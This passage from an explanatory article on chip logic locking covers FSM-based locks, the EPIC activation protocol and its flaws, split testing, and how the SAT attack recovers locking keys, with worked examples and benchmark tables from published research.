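The assumption about design software is the weakest in practice. Ordinary design software is built to make circuits small and fast, not to hide anything. Koushanfar generates the passwords with a real hash function, SHA-2, but does not describe a hash circuit on the chip that would check them. The proof also covers only an attacker who needs the passwords. She relies on PUF-dependent transitions and the cost of redesign to stop an attacker who forces the chip straight into *q*₀.

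The new construction has more overhead than the old one. With 20 added flip-flops and 64-bit passwords, each chip key is at least 512 bits long. Area grew by an average of 73 percent across the test circuits and 13 percent across the larger half, while delay grew by about 1 percent. Koushanfar also built the lock into a decoder for H.264, a common video format, on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. With 20 added flip-flops and a 1,024-bit key, the decoder needed 6.7 percent more gates and about 13 percent more of the FPGA's look-up tables. The lock therefore fits into a realistic design with tolerable overhead, although the figures leave out the PUF.

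### When the starting state changes

Each chip key fits only one starting state, so small changes in a PUF's output can stop a paying customer's legitimate chip from working. Koushanfar (2011), in *Integrated Circuits Metering for Piracy Protection and Digital Rights Management*, attributes these changes to noise, temperature and circuit instability. One wrong bit is enough to start the chip in a different state, often far from the expected one, where the stored key fails.

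The PUF design in the 2007 scheme had 96 percent stable bits, according to its inventors. If unstable bits occur independently, only about 29 percent of chips with 30 PUF bits would have no unstable bits, and with 100 bits the share falls below 2 percent. Nearly every chip of a realistic size would therefore need correction.

Saving the first PUF answer in memory and loading it each time would solve the problem, but the foundry could then load one activated chip's answer into all the others. With an error-correcting code, the designer computes check bits from the first answer and sends them with the key, and the chip uses them to correct later answers. The check bits need not be secret, because the foundry already knows the PUF's answer and the secret lies in the transition table. Alkabani and Koushanfar suggest an alternative with less overhead, in which the state machine treats similar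 PUF answers as equivalent. This tolerates errors but makes guessing easier, which they would offset with black holes. Error correction is a plausible remedy, but none of these papers tracks activated chips through years of ageing.

### Reading the states from the netlist

*On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation* (Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can bypass the lock without finding the chip key. Their software searches the netlist for groups of flip-flops that feed back into one another and control other parts of the chip, then examines the control signals. The added states do no useful work, so in this scheme the control signals respond only to the original states, and the logic behind the signals reveals which states those are. In one test circuit, a control signal turned on only when nine flip-flops held the pattern 100000101, which marked that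 pattern as a probable working state.

The software follows the transitions from there. An original state leads only to other original states or to black holes, so the search never enters the huge set of added states. Black holes are easy to recognise because no path leads back from them. The reset state is often easy to find too. In a circuit for the hash function SHA-3, one control signal was on in only one state and was wired to the reset inputs of 1,608 flip-flops. The attacker then changes the design so that every chip starts in the reset state.

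Fyrbiak and colleagues tried this on an encryption circuit, the SHA-3 circuit and a communication interface. For the slowest of the three, finding the flip-flops took about 38 minutes on an ordinary laptop, and tracing the states took 17.5 minutes. No original implementation was available, so they built the locked versions themselves, with only 256 added states. A larger version would protect the chip key, because working out the full table takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by 2ⁱ for *i* input bits, which is infeasible with Koushanfar's 64-bit inputs. But it would not prevent the attacker from changing the starting state, because that attack ignores the added states.

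The tests used FPGA designs, where changing a starting state means editing a configuration value. To make the same change, a foundry would have to alter its masks, which Koushanfar's proof assumes is too expensive. If the foundry can afford the change, it pays once and every later chip starts unlocked.

The tools have since become easier to obtain. *Highway to HAL* (2019) describes an open-source program that extracted the unlocking key of HARPOON, a related scheme, from a netlist and then removed the lock. *Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT* (Geist, Meade and colleagues, 2023) aims to list a circuit's states faster. Defenders also want this ability, because many schemes add their states to a finished netlist.

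Fyrbiak and colleagues suggest making the added states produce false outputs, so that the control signals no longer reveal which states are original. They caution that this is unsuitable for a controller that moves physical equipment. Stavrinos, Chalagiannis and Kalligeros (2025), in *FSMlock*, find that most locks of this family still leave the original machine separable or partly accessible. Their scheme uses two keys to disguise every state, including the reset state. In their tests, two attacks that use an activated chip recovered key bits about as well as random guessing would. But the keys are constants held in protected memory, as in a combinational lock, so a designer who wants to count chips still needs another way to make activation specific to each chip.

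## Activating chips one by one with public-key cryptography

EPIC, the scheme that introduced key gates, makes activation specific to each chip by encrypting the shared internal key separately for each one. Roy, Koushanfar and Markov wanted the foundry to activate chips on site while the designer answered its requests remotely, so that nobody had to ship chips back to the designer. The scheme uses RSA, a public-key system that can both encrypt and sign messages. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

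### The protocol, message by message

The inventors published a corrected protocol in *Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2010). The activation steps below follow the descriptions by Koushanfar and by Engels and colleagues.

1. Before manufacture, the designer generates a master key pair. The private master key never leaves the designer. The public one becomes part of the circuit, so every chip contains it. The designer also picks the internal key at random, late in the design process so that nobody can steal it earlier.
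2. When a new chip first receives power, it uses a PUF or a random number generator to create an RSA key pair of its own, which it burns into fuses.
3. The foundry reads out the chip's public key and sends it to the designer. It signs this message with a private key of its own and may add a time stamp or serial number.
4. The designer encrypts the internal key with the chip's public key, then signs the encrypted result with the private master key. The encrypted result and the signature together form the chip key.
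5. The foundry enters the chip key. The chip checks the signature with the public master key, decrypts the internal key with its own private key and passes it to the key gates.
6. The foundry tests the unlocked chip and ships it if it works.

In an example with very small numbers, the internal key is 13, and "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. Chip A has the public key (3, 33) and the private exponent 7. The designer computes 13³ mod 33 = 19 and signs that number with the private master exponent 43, which gives 19⁴³ mod 77 = 61. The chip key is the pair (19, 61). Chip A uses the public master key (7, 77) to check that 61⁷ mod 77 = 19, then computes 19⁷ mod 33 = 13 and unlocks.

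Chip B has the public key (3, 55) and the private exponent 27. If the foundry enters chip A's key into chip B, the signature check passes because the designer signed the number 19. But chip B then computes 19²⁷ mod 55 = 24, which is the wrong internal key. Numbers this small offer no security, since anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private exponent. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

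| Key | Who creates it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal key | Designer | The designer and every activated chip |
| Private master key | Designer | The designer only |
| Public master key | Designer | Everyone, since it is in every chip |
| Chip's private key | The chip | That chip only |
| Chip's public key | The chip | The chip, the foundry and the designer |
| Chip key | Designer | The foundry, for use in one chip |
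| Foundry's key pair | Foundry | The foundry keeps the private half; the designer has the public half |

An eavesdropper on the line sees the chip's public key and the chip key. He can count the activations, but he cannot recover the internal key without the private key in the chip's fuses. The chip key he recorded also fails on every other chip. The designer can also encrypt the whole reply with the foundry's public key, so that only the foundry can read it.

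Someone who can alter the messages is more dangerous, because he could replace the chip's public key with his own and the designer would then encrypt the internal key for him. The foundry's signature in step 3 stops an outsider from doing this, but not the foundry. No step in the protocol proves that a public key came from a chip, so the foundry can generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, send in the public key as if it were a chip's, and decrypt the reply to read the internal key.

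In the corrected protocol, surplus chips stay locked even if the foundry learns the internal key, because the chip has no input for that key and accepts only chip keys that carry the designer's signature. However, the foundry then knows what the circuit does. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) likewise states that a separate key for each chip protects against overproduction but not against design theft, and that a foundry with the internal key can build it into altered masks, an attack that a later section covers.

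### An error in the order of operations

The first version of EPIC, from 2008, did not have this protection. Maes, Schellekens and colleagues (2009) examined it and a second scheme from the same group in *Analysis and Design of Active IC Metering Schemes*. They found a problem in step 4, where the designer both encrypts and signs. If *K* is the internal key, E is encryption with one chip's public key and S is the designer's signature, then the chip key is safe when the designer encrypts first, giving S(E(*K*)), but unsafe when the designer signs first, giving E(S(*K*)).

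In the unsafe order, the signed internal key S(*K*) is the same for every chip. A foundry that obtains it once, for instance by submitting a public key it generated itself, can encrypt it for any surplus chip. The chip decrypts the message, verifies the signature and unlocks. The foundry can therefore activate as many chips as it likes after a single request to the designer. In the safe order, the signature covers a number made for one chip, so each further chip needs a new signature from the designer.

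Accounts differ on how serious the mistake was. Engels and colleagues call it an error that let an attacker retrieve the internal key. Plaza and Markov, one of whom co-invented EPIC, call it a "step-ordering ambiguity" that the journal version clarified. Koushanfar, another inventor, says that EPIC is vulnerable if the designer performs the steps in the wrong order. Even an ambiguity is a security risk, because an engineer can pick the unsafe order and never notice, since legitimate chips unlock either way.

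### Smaller circuits and other protocols

An RSA engine that can generate keys, decrypt messages and check signatures needs a lot of circuitry, and a chip may use it only once. Maes and colleagues therefore proposed more efficient versions of both schemes, along with a simpler activation protocol based on PUFs.

A PUF cannot simply replace the RSA engine. In the 2012 scheme from the opening section, a chip XORs its chip key with its PUF output. The scheme's inventors argued that a PUF can be much smaller than an RSA engine and just as secure. Engels and colleagues object that the inventors never explained how the designer learns the PUF output, which the designer needs to calculate the chip key. If the foundry reads the output and sends it to the designer, the scheme fails. A foundry that knows the output 0110 and receives the chip key 1101 can XOR the two to get the internal key 1011, and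 then calculate a chip key for every surplus chip whose PUF it can read. With EPIC, the foundry has to read out only the chip's public key, which does not reveal the private one.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method, also saves space because it needs shorter keys than RSA for similar security. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that uses it to activate the chip and authenticate the user. The user's signature incorporates the output of the chip's PUF.

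The second scheme that Maes and colleagues examined locks the bus, the shared wiring that carries data between the blocks of a chip. One block scrambles its data with a key, and the others need the key to read it. In the improved version, the designer and the chip agree on this key using the Diffie–Hellman method. Both know a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The designer picks a secret *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, while the chip picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 7 and *b* = 9, the designer sends 17, the chip sends 11, and both compute 7. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and 11 would have to work out *a* or *b* to find the key. With a well-chosen prime of hundreds of digits, no known method for ordinary computers can do that in a reasonable time.

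Steffi Roy (not Jarrod Roy, who invented EPIC), Hashemi and colleagues argue in *Active IC Metering Protocol Security Revisited and Enhanced with Oblivious Transfer* that *b* is vulnerable because the chip generates it while in the foundry's hands and stores it in permanent memory. The foundry might steal *b* from that memory, or disturb the chip with a laser or a sudden change in voltage to force *b* to a predictable value such as all ones.

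Their remedy is oblivious transfer, a procedure in which a sender has two messages and a receiver gets exactly one of them. The sender does not learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Here the designer is the sender and the chip is the receiver. In the simpler of their two versions, the exchange runs like this:

- The designer sends a random number *C*.
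- The chip picks a secret *k* and computes two public keys, *g*ᵏ and *C*/*g*ᵏ. It sends both, and their order depends on which message it wants.
- The designer checks that the two keys multiply to *C*, then encrypts one message with each key.
- The chip can decrypt only the message encrypted with *g*ᵏ, because it does not know the private key that matches *C*/*g*ᵏ.

The two messages are two candidate values of *b*, both chosen by the designer. The designer computes the bus key for each candidate and checks that one of the keys matches the chip's. This check would expose anyone who had tampered with the exchange. Roy and colleagues estimate that an ordinary 2.5 GHz processor could perform about 1,041 of these transfers per second. Their other version rests on fewer mathematical assumptions but would allow only about 56 per second. Either is fast enough, since 100,000 chips would take half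 an hour at the slower rate.

The gain in security is smaller than it looks, because the chip still has to pick *k* at random, and a foundry that could force *b* to a known value could try the same trick on *k*. The advantage is that *k* has to stay secret only during the exchange and need not be stored afterwards. The analysis also assumes that the foundry cannot afford to change its masks.

### Why EPIC unlocks a chip before testing it

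The designer cannot learn from any of these protocols how many activated chips work. A chip locked with XOR gates gives wrong outputs until it is activated, so it fails its factory test even if it has no defects. EPIC therefore activates each chip before the test. The foundry can then obtain extra keys by under-reporting its yield, as it can with the state-machine lock.

Suppose the designer orders 100,000 chips, and the foundry requests 120,000 activations and reports 20,000 chips as defective. Let *N* be the number of chips ordered, *y* the true yield (the share of chips that work) and *r* the yield that the foundry reports. The foundry requests *N*/*r* keys and ends up with a surplus of

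*N*(*y*/*r* − 1)

working chips. In the example *r* is 83.3 percent, so a true yield of 90 percent leaves 8,000 surplus chips and a true yield of 95 percent leaves 14,000.

This is a serious gap, but the lock still limits overproduction, which an unlocked design does not. The foundry cannot have more working chips than keys, and it has to justify every extra key with a reported defect. The designer could also ask for the rejected chips back and test a sample. That would make false defect reports riskier, but the designer would need its own test equipment.

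Early activation also gives the foundry information. Plaza and Markov point out that the foundry can watch the unlocked circuit at work during the test, which may make the internal key easier to find. *Reverse Engineering and Logic Locking*, a set of UNSW lecture notes, distinguishes pre-test activation, as in EPIC, from post-test activation, in which the chip receives its key only after passing the test. With pre-test activation, software prepares the test patterns for a chip that holds the correct key, so the patterns can also contain clues to it. *Activation of logic encrypted chips* (Yasin, Saeed and colleagues, 2016) compares the two approaches.

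### Climbing to the key

Plaza and Markov measured how much the test data reveals about the key. Their hill-climbing attack, explained in an earlier section, works best when each key gate affects an output that no other key gate affects. The attacker can then determine each bit separately and find a 64-bit key in about 64 comparisons.

They inserted 32, 64 or 128 XOR key gates at random positions in ten test circuits and ran the attack four times on each. A run failed if it reached a million keys or two hours without success. The table gives the number of successful runs and the average number of keys tried for five of the circuits.

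| Circuit | Logic gates | 32 key gates | 64 key gates | 128 key gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c880 | 383 | 4 of 4 (65,560 keys) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| sasc | 1,651 | 4 of 4 (42 keys) | 4 of 4 (1,334 keys) | 1 of 4 (174,517 keys) |
| spi | 10,109 | 4 of 4 (605 keys) | 4 of 4 (2,290 keys) | 3 of 4 (13,112 keys) |
| tv80 | 22,575 | 4 of 4 (333 keys) | 3 of 4 (1,727 keys) | 0 of 4 |
| systemcaes | 26,717 | 4 of 4 (91 keys) | 4 of 4 (2,247 keys) | 2 of 4 (489 keys) |

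Across all ten circuits, the attack succeeded in every run with 32 key gates, in 34 of 40 runs with 64 and in 8 of 40 with 128. Larger circuits were no safer, and the smallest resisted best because its key gates were so close together that they interfered with one another and hid the effect of each bit. Most full-size chips have far more room between key gates, which makes the attack easier.

The search often found a key that passed every test pattern but was still wrong. Plaza and Markov's program therefore collected several such keys, fixed the bits on which they agreed and searched again for the rest. This worked because even a failed run usually got most of the bits right.

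The attack reveals EPIC's internal key, but the foundry cannot enter that key without a small change to its masks. Plaza and Markov therefore say it would be misleading to call EPIC either secure or defeated. They conclude that nobody should activate chips at the factory that makes them.

### A lock that passes the test

Plaza and Markov designed a lock that gives the right answers to the test patterns whatever the key, so that chips can be activated outside the factory. For example, a wire *x* might carry 0, 1 and 0 on three test patterns, while another wire *z* carries 0, 1 and 1. On these patterns *z* is 1 whenever *x* is 1, so *x* AND *z* is the same as *x*. The two differ on any other input where *x* is 1 and *z* is 0. The designer adds a multiplexer that passes either *x* or *x* AND *z*, depending on a key bit. With the wrong bit, the chip still passes its test but makes mistakes in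 use. Because every key produces the same test results, an attacker can't find the right one by hill climbing on the test data.

Across the ten circuits, the share of wires that could take such a lock ranged from 34 to 86 percent, so suitable pairs were easy to find. Adding 64 locks increased the area of the largest circuit by about 0.5 percent and that of the smallest by 33 percent. Tests for manufacturing defects detected almost the same share of faults as before locking, and in most circuits about 90 percent of faults produced the same outputs as in the unlocked version. If a wrong key bit hides a wire from the tests, the foundry can repeat them with other random keys. Each repetition roughly halves the number of hidden wires, so even in the worst case of 64, only about two remain hidden after five repetitions.

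This lock also makes overproduction easier to detect from the number of keys requested. The foundry finds the good chips first and requests keys only for those, so an order of 100,000 chips needs about 100,000 keys, and a request for 120,000 looks suspicious.

With this lock, however, a surplus chip passes the factory's own tests without any key, so a dishonest foundry could sell it to a buyer who repeats only those tests, and the errors would appear later in use. The lock also does not stop an attacker who has bought an activated chip and can try inputs outside the test set, although Plaza and Markov expect that comparing enough outputs might take too much simulation to be practical.

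FORTIS, another activation scheme, lets the foundry test locked chips more directly. According to *COMA* (2019), it connects the key registers to the chip's scan chain, so the foundry can load arbitrary test values into them and look for defective gates before the chip has its real key. This creates the risk that Plaza and Markov warn about. If the foundry learns the internal key, it may be able to load that key by the same route, unless the chip ignores values loaded this way in normal operation.

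*COMA* proposes keys that work only once, so a key that activates a chip for testing cannot activate that chip or any other chip later. A designer could then issue 120,000 keys for testing and only 100,000 for the chips it wants to sell.

### Splitting the test from the factory

Plaza and Markov use the term "split test" for dividing manufacture and testing between separate companies at separate sites. In their own version, the foundry tests the locked chips and sends them to a trusted facility, where the designer unlocks them. The foundry never handles an activated chip, but the designer loses EPIC's main convenience of not having to ship chips for activation.

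*Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) proposes leaving the test equipment at the foundry but having the designer judge the results. Circuits on the chip scramble the test responses, so the foundry has to send them to the designer, who decides which chips have passed and supplies the keys. In the example above, the foundry could not pass off 20,000 good chips as defective, because only the designer would know which ones were good. Any chips the foundry did not report would stay locked.

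The same arrangement deals with foundries selling chips that failed the test, a fraud that simply counting chips would not detect. *CSST* (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, 2014) targets rejected chips as well as unlicensed ones, and warns that badly tested chips could have catastrophic consequences in critical applications. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extends the protection to companies that license parts of a design to the chip's designer, since they also lose money from unlicensed copies.

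Split testing is the most complete defence against under-reported yield, but Plaza and Markov criticize the 2013 scheme for needing cryptographic circuits on the chip and substantial infrastructure for remote testing. They also note that foundries use test results to find and fix problems in their process. A foundry that cannot read the results has to wait for the designer to decode them and send them back. That delay would matter most on a new manufacturing process, where yields are still low and the foundry has the most to learn.

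Industry lagged behind researchers on activation. Plaza and Markov wrote that the big makers of chip-design software began exploring products against chip piracy only in late 2013. They also observed that the 2013 revision of IEEE 1149.1, a chip-testing standard, focused on authenticating chips and detecting illegal ones, which is closer to passive metering than to activation.

A more recent approach is to count chips during production. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes CITADEL, a security block that registers each new chip with an asset-management system. CITADEL combines PUF outputs from several parts of the chip by XOR and hashes the result into a 256-bit identifier. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys, handles part of the communication even though it sits in an untrusted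 factory. CITADEL's designers accept this because the module carries only a small share of the traffic, which they expect engineers to secure separately. The system counts only the chips that the foundry enrols, so the designer still needs a lock to keep unregistered chips from working.

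## How the SAT attack recovers the key

Activation protocols such as EPIC protect the internal key while it is being delivered to a chip, but an attacker can bypass them if he can work out the key from a working chip's outputs. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, showed how to do this and broke 418 of the 441 locked circuits they tried. El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara independently devised the same attack that year, according to *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication*. They used it against camouflaged chips, in which gates of different types look alike under a microscope.

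The attack is named after the SAT (satisfiability) solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

### A criterion for the right key

The inventors of EPIC did not think a SAT solver alone could defeat their lock. The locked netlist computes some function under every key, and nothing in it shows which function is intended. They wrote, in a line quoted in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication*, that the locked netlist "gives no criterion to check for possible" keys. On this view, an attacker would need the original netlist for comparison, but an attacker who had it would not need the key.

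Subramanyan and colleagues used an activated chip in place of the original netlist. An attacker can test keys against its outputs, because a key is wrong if it makes the locked circuit's output differ from the chip's on even one input.

The attacker must still choose the inputs well. Guin and Subramanyan (2019) begin their conference tutorial, *Logic Locking*, with a naive version in which the attacker tries many random inputs and has the solver find a key that fits all the outputs. Two keys can agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next one, so he cannot tell when he has tried enough. In the two-bit circuit from the section on key gates, if he tried three inputs that all had *c* = 1, he could not distinguish the correct key, (0,1), from (1,1), which is wrong on half of all inputs.

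### The netlist, the chip and the scan chain

The foundry can extract the locked netlist from the layout file. It must also identify which inputs carry key bits, which is easy because ordinary inputs connect to the chip's pins or flip-flops, while key inputs come from a protected memory or, in EPIC, from the decryption circuit.

The attacker also needs an activated chip. El Massad and his co-authors consider this a strong assumption, because chips made for government agencies may never go on sale and a foundry cannot buy a copy of a chip that it is making for the first time. The objection is reasonable for design theft but weaker for overproduction of commercial chips, since a foundry that still has the masks can wait until the chip is on sale, buy one, and print its surplus then. Under EPIC the foundry does not have to wait, because the protocol activates chips at the foundry.

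The attacker also has to reach the logic between the flip-flops, which he does through the scan chain. A flip-flop normally takes its next bit from the logic in front of it. In a chip with a scan chain, each flip-flop also has a wire from its neighbour, and a test signal makes it take the neighbour's bit instead. In test mode the flip-flops therefore form a queue in which every bit moves one place per clock tick. One query goes as follows:

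- The attacker shifts a pattern of his choice into the flip-flops.
- He switches the chip to normal mode for one tick, so that the logic computes and the flip-flops store the results.
- He switches back to test mode and shifts the results out.

With 10,000 flip-flops in one scan chain and a 10 MHz test clock, a query takes about two milliseconds. The flip-flops serve as extra inputs and outputs, so the attacker can treat the logic between them as one combinational circuit.

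A designer can disable the scan chain before selling the chip, as the Air Force Research Laboratory report recommends. This does not help against a foundry that activates chips before testing them, because the foundry then has an unlocked chip with a working scan chain. If activation happens elsewhere after testing, the foundry has to buy a chip and either re-enable its scan chain or carry out the attack without it.

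*On SAT-Based Attacks On Encrypted Sequential Logic Circuits*, by Kasarabada, Chen and Vemuri, tests the SAT attack on circuits with flip-flops but no scan access. Designers who lock circuits with flip-flops often assume that the attack needs this access. Without a scan chain, the attacker can set only the input pins, so he has to look for a sequence of inputs that eventually makes two keys give different outputs. The usual method adds a copy of the circuit to the formula for each clock tick, so the formula keeps growing. Even if no sequence of ten ticks separates the keys, one of eleven might. The attack is therefore slower and its result less certain without a scan chain, but it is still possible.

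### The algorithm

The attacker knows the locked circuit's function *C*′(*x*, *k*) from the netlist and can use the chip to obtain the correct output *C*(*x*) for any input *x*.

1. He writes a formula for two copies of the locked circuit. They share the input *x* but have separate keys, *k*ₐ and *k*ᵦ, and the formula requires their outputs to differ. Engineers call this double circuit a miter.
2. He runs the SAT solver on the formula. If the solver succeeds, it returns two keys and an input *x* on which they disagree. This is a distinguishing input.
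3. He feeds *x* to the activated chip and reads the output *y*.
4. He adds two constraints to the formula, *C*′(*x*, *k*ₐ) = *y* and *C*′(*x*, *k*ᵦ) = *y*. From now on, the solver can use only keys that agree with the chip on *x*.
5. He goes back to step 2 and continues until the solver proves that no distinguishing input is left.
6. He drops the requirement that the outputs differ and has the solver find any key that meets all the constraints. That key unlocks the circuit.

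Solvers accept formulas only in a particular form, a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause joins variables or their opposites with OR. Rewriting a whole circuit this way directly could make the formula grow exponentially. Guin and Subramanyan describe the standard remedy, which is to give every wire a variable of its own and write a few clauses for each gate. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *d*, the clauses are

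(NOT *a* OR NOT *b* OR *d*), (*a* OR NOT *d*) and (*b* OR NOT *d*).

The length of the formula is then proportional to the number of gates. In the worst case, the time that all known methods take to solve a satisfiability problem can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but formulas from real circuits are usually much easier. According to Guin and Subramanyan, modern solvers regularly handle practical problems with millions of variables, and chip designers rely on them every day to check their circuits.

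### Why the surviving key works

The correct key *k*\* meets every constraint, because every output *y* came from a chip that holds *k*\*. Suppose that the attack returns a key *k*⁺ that gives a wrong output on some input *x*. Then *k*⁺ and *k*\* both meet all the constraints and disagree on *x*, so *x* is a distinguishing input. But the attack ends only when the solver has proved that no distinguishing inputs remain. So any key the attack returns gives the right output on every input.

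The bits of *k*⁺ need not match those of *k*\*. For example, when two XOR key gates sit in a row on one wire, 00 and 11 work equally well. The attack may return either pair, and a foundry can use whichever it gets.

The attack must end because each query removes at least one key. On a distinguishing input, two of the remaining keys give different outputs, and the chip's output can match at most one of them. An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values and the correct one is never removed, so the attack needs at most 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

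### Two queries for four keys

The locked version of the worked circuit is

*g* = (((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) OR *c*) XNOR *k*₂.

At the start all four keys are possible. Suppose the solver returns the input *abc* = 001 with the keys (0,1) and (0,0), for which the locked circuit outputs 1 and 0 respectively. The attacker feeds 001 to the chip and reads a 1. For this input the OR gate outputs 1 whatever *k*₁ is, so the new constraint reduces to 1 XNOR *k*₂ = 1, which means *k*₂ = 1. This rules out (0,0) and also (1,0), which was not one of the keys the solver returned.

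Only (0,1) and (1,1) are left. Both give the same output whenever *c* is 1, so the solver has to find an input with *c* = 0, such as 000. The chip outputs 0, and the constraint becomes *k*₁ XNOR *k*₂ = 0, so the two key bits differ. As *k*₂ is 1, *k*₁ must be 0. The solver finds no further distinguishing input and returns (0,1).

The order of the queries does not matter in this circuit. Whichever of the eight inputs the attack queries first, the result removes two wrong keys, and the second query removes the remaining one.

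The sensitization attack, which exposes one key bit at a time, used the same two queries. The difference appears on circuits that resist sensitization, such as

*h* = (*a* XOR *k*₁) AND (*b* XOR *k*₂),

where neither key bit can reach the output without help from the other. The SAT attack tests whole keys, so it has no need to isolate a bit. Let the correct key be 00. If the solver happens to pick *ab* = 11, only the correct key gives a 1, the chip outputs 1 and the attack is over. If the solver starts with 00 instead, only the key 11 gives a 1, the chip outputs 0 and a single key drops out. At worst the attack takes three queries.

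### When the chip's output is unreliable

The proof assumes that the attacker reads every output correctly. Suppose that in the worked circuit he reads a 0 for the input 001 instead of the correct 1. The constraint becomes *k*₂ = 0, which permanently rules out the correct key. The next query, 000, returns 0 and leaves the key (1,0). The solver then finds no distinguishing input, and the attack ends normally with a key that is wrong on half of all inputs.

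*On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Ahmed and Shamsi, 2026) studies attacks on chips whose outputs are unreliable. It cites a lock that deliberately adds randomness to outputs read through the scan chain. The paper proposes repeating each query, taking the majority output and using a solver that works with probabilities. If each reading is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority of five readings is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Repetition does not help if the readings are wrong exactly half the time, because they then carry no information.

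The basic method worked poorly on circuits with more than a few tens of gates. A faster version gathers good queries with less computation and runs the slow solver only once, at the end. Noise is therefore an obstacle to the SAT attack, but it is also a problem for the designer, because the foundry needs reliable outputs to test the chips.

### What the attack broke

The 441 circuits in the 2015 study covered six published locking schemes, and the attack worked against all of them, including the strong logic locking of 2012, which was designed to stop sensitization. The researchers also wrote an algorithm for partial breaks, which recovers some key bits when the full attack fails. *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, a web post that announced the study and released the attack program, adds that decryption succeeded even in "ridiculous scenarios" in which locking increased the circuit's area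 by 50 percent. Adding more key gates was therefore not a reliable defence.

The attack needed few queries. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Zhong and Guin, 2022) gives figures for six standard test circuits with strong logic locking and, for comparison, for each circuit's largest single-output logic cone, locked separately. An iteration is one pass through the loop, including the last pass, in which the solver finds nothing.

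| Circuit | Outputs | Key bits, whole circuit | Iterations | Key bits, largest cone | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 7 | 80 | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| c880 | 32 | 192 | 76 | 50 | 80 |
| c1355 | 32 | 137 | 29 | 17 | 33 |
| c1908 | 25 | 220 | 110 | 92 | 123 |
| c3540 | 22 | 167 | 40 | 58 | 40 |
| c5315 | 123 | 231 | 55 | 78 | 60 |

The original program always starts with two extra queries, all zeros and all ones, and makes one more query in total than it has iterations. Recovering a 192-bit key on c880 took 77 queries. Trying keys in random order would have taken about 2¹⁹¹ attempts.

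Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo write that SAT attacks can reveal a key in seconds, though they point out that researchers usually test attacks and defences on small benchmarks. Commercial chips are much larger, but their size protects the designer less than one might expect, because an attacker with scan access can discard all the logic that no key gate affects and attack the rest in pieces. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on the size and structure of the logic around the key gates, which also determine how much area and delay the locking adds.

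Of the circuits the attack failed to break, c2670 was the most resistant. This was surprising because it is small, and the collection also contained multipliers and an implementation of the DES cipher. Guin and Subramanyan trace its resistance to a part of the circuit where many signals, each with its own XOR key gate, feed one large AND function. It is a bigger version of *h*, in which only one input pattern gives a 1. Each query therefore checks a single key, and with *n* such gates the attacker needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ queries on average. With 30 gates, that is roughly 537 million. Designers soon began adding such structures on purpose, as the next section describes.

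### How one query removes many keys

The SAT attack is practical because a typical query eliminates a large share of the remaining keys, including huge numbers that the solver never tested. Each query is guaranteed to eliminate at least one key, but eliminating them one at a time would take far too long against a 128-bit lock.

Zhong and Guin explain this by writing out what the solver learns. Once the attacker knows an input and its output, he can fill in those values in the locked circuit and only the key bits remain unknown. Each query thus adds an equation in the key bits. Their example has four inputs, one output and a three-bit key:

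*y* = *k*₀ XOR [((*x*₀ AND *x*₁) XOR *k*₁) AND ((*x*₂ AND *x*₃) XNOR *k*₂)].

The correct key, *k*₀*k*₁*k*₂ = 001, makes the circuit an AND of all four inputs. The attack runs like this:

| Input | Chip's output | What the solver learns | Keys left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1 | NOT *k*₀ = (NOT *k*₁) AND *k*₂ | 001, 100, 110, 111 |
| 1101 | 0 | *k*₀ = (NOT *k*₁) AND (NOT *k*₂) | 001, 100 |
| 0111 | 0 | *k*₀ = *k*₁ AND *k*₂ | 001 |

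The three equations reduce the eight possible keys to four, then two, then one, although no single equation fixes a key bit by itself.

If this halving continues on a larger circuit, the attacker needs about *n* queries for an *n*-bit key instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries. It will continue as long as a typical wrong key gives a wrong output about half the time, because each query then rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. Designers had aimed for this level of output corruption to make surplus chips useless to buyers, but it also speeds up the SAT attack.

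A circuit with several outputs helps the attacker further, because each query then yields several equations. In the table of six circuits, the attack needed about as many iterations for a small key behind one output as for a much larger key spread over the whole circuit. On c880, the attack took slightly longer to recover 50 key bits in a single cone than 192 bits in the full circuit.

*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* measures this progress in bits. If *V* keys still fit all the outputs seen so far, the attacker lacks log₂ *V* bits. In the worked circuit, the count goes from two bits to one and then to zero. On average, a query cannot supply more bits than the circuit has outputs. The circuit c432 has seven outputs and an 80-bit key, so if every key makes it behave differently, finding the key takes at least 12 queries on average. The attack used 25, which leaves little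 room for improvement through a cleverer choice of inputs. The same paper counts the surviving keys exactly for 70 locked circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware-security benchmarks. In every case, fewer bits remained unknown than the advertised key length.

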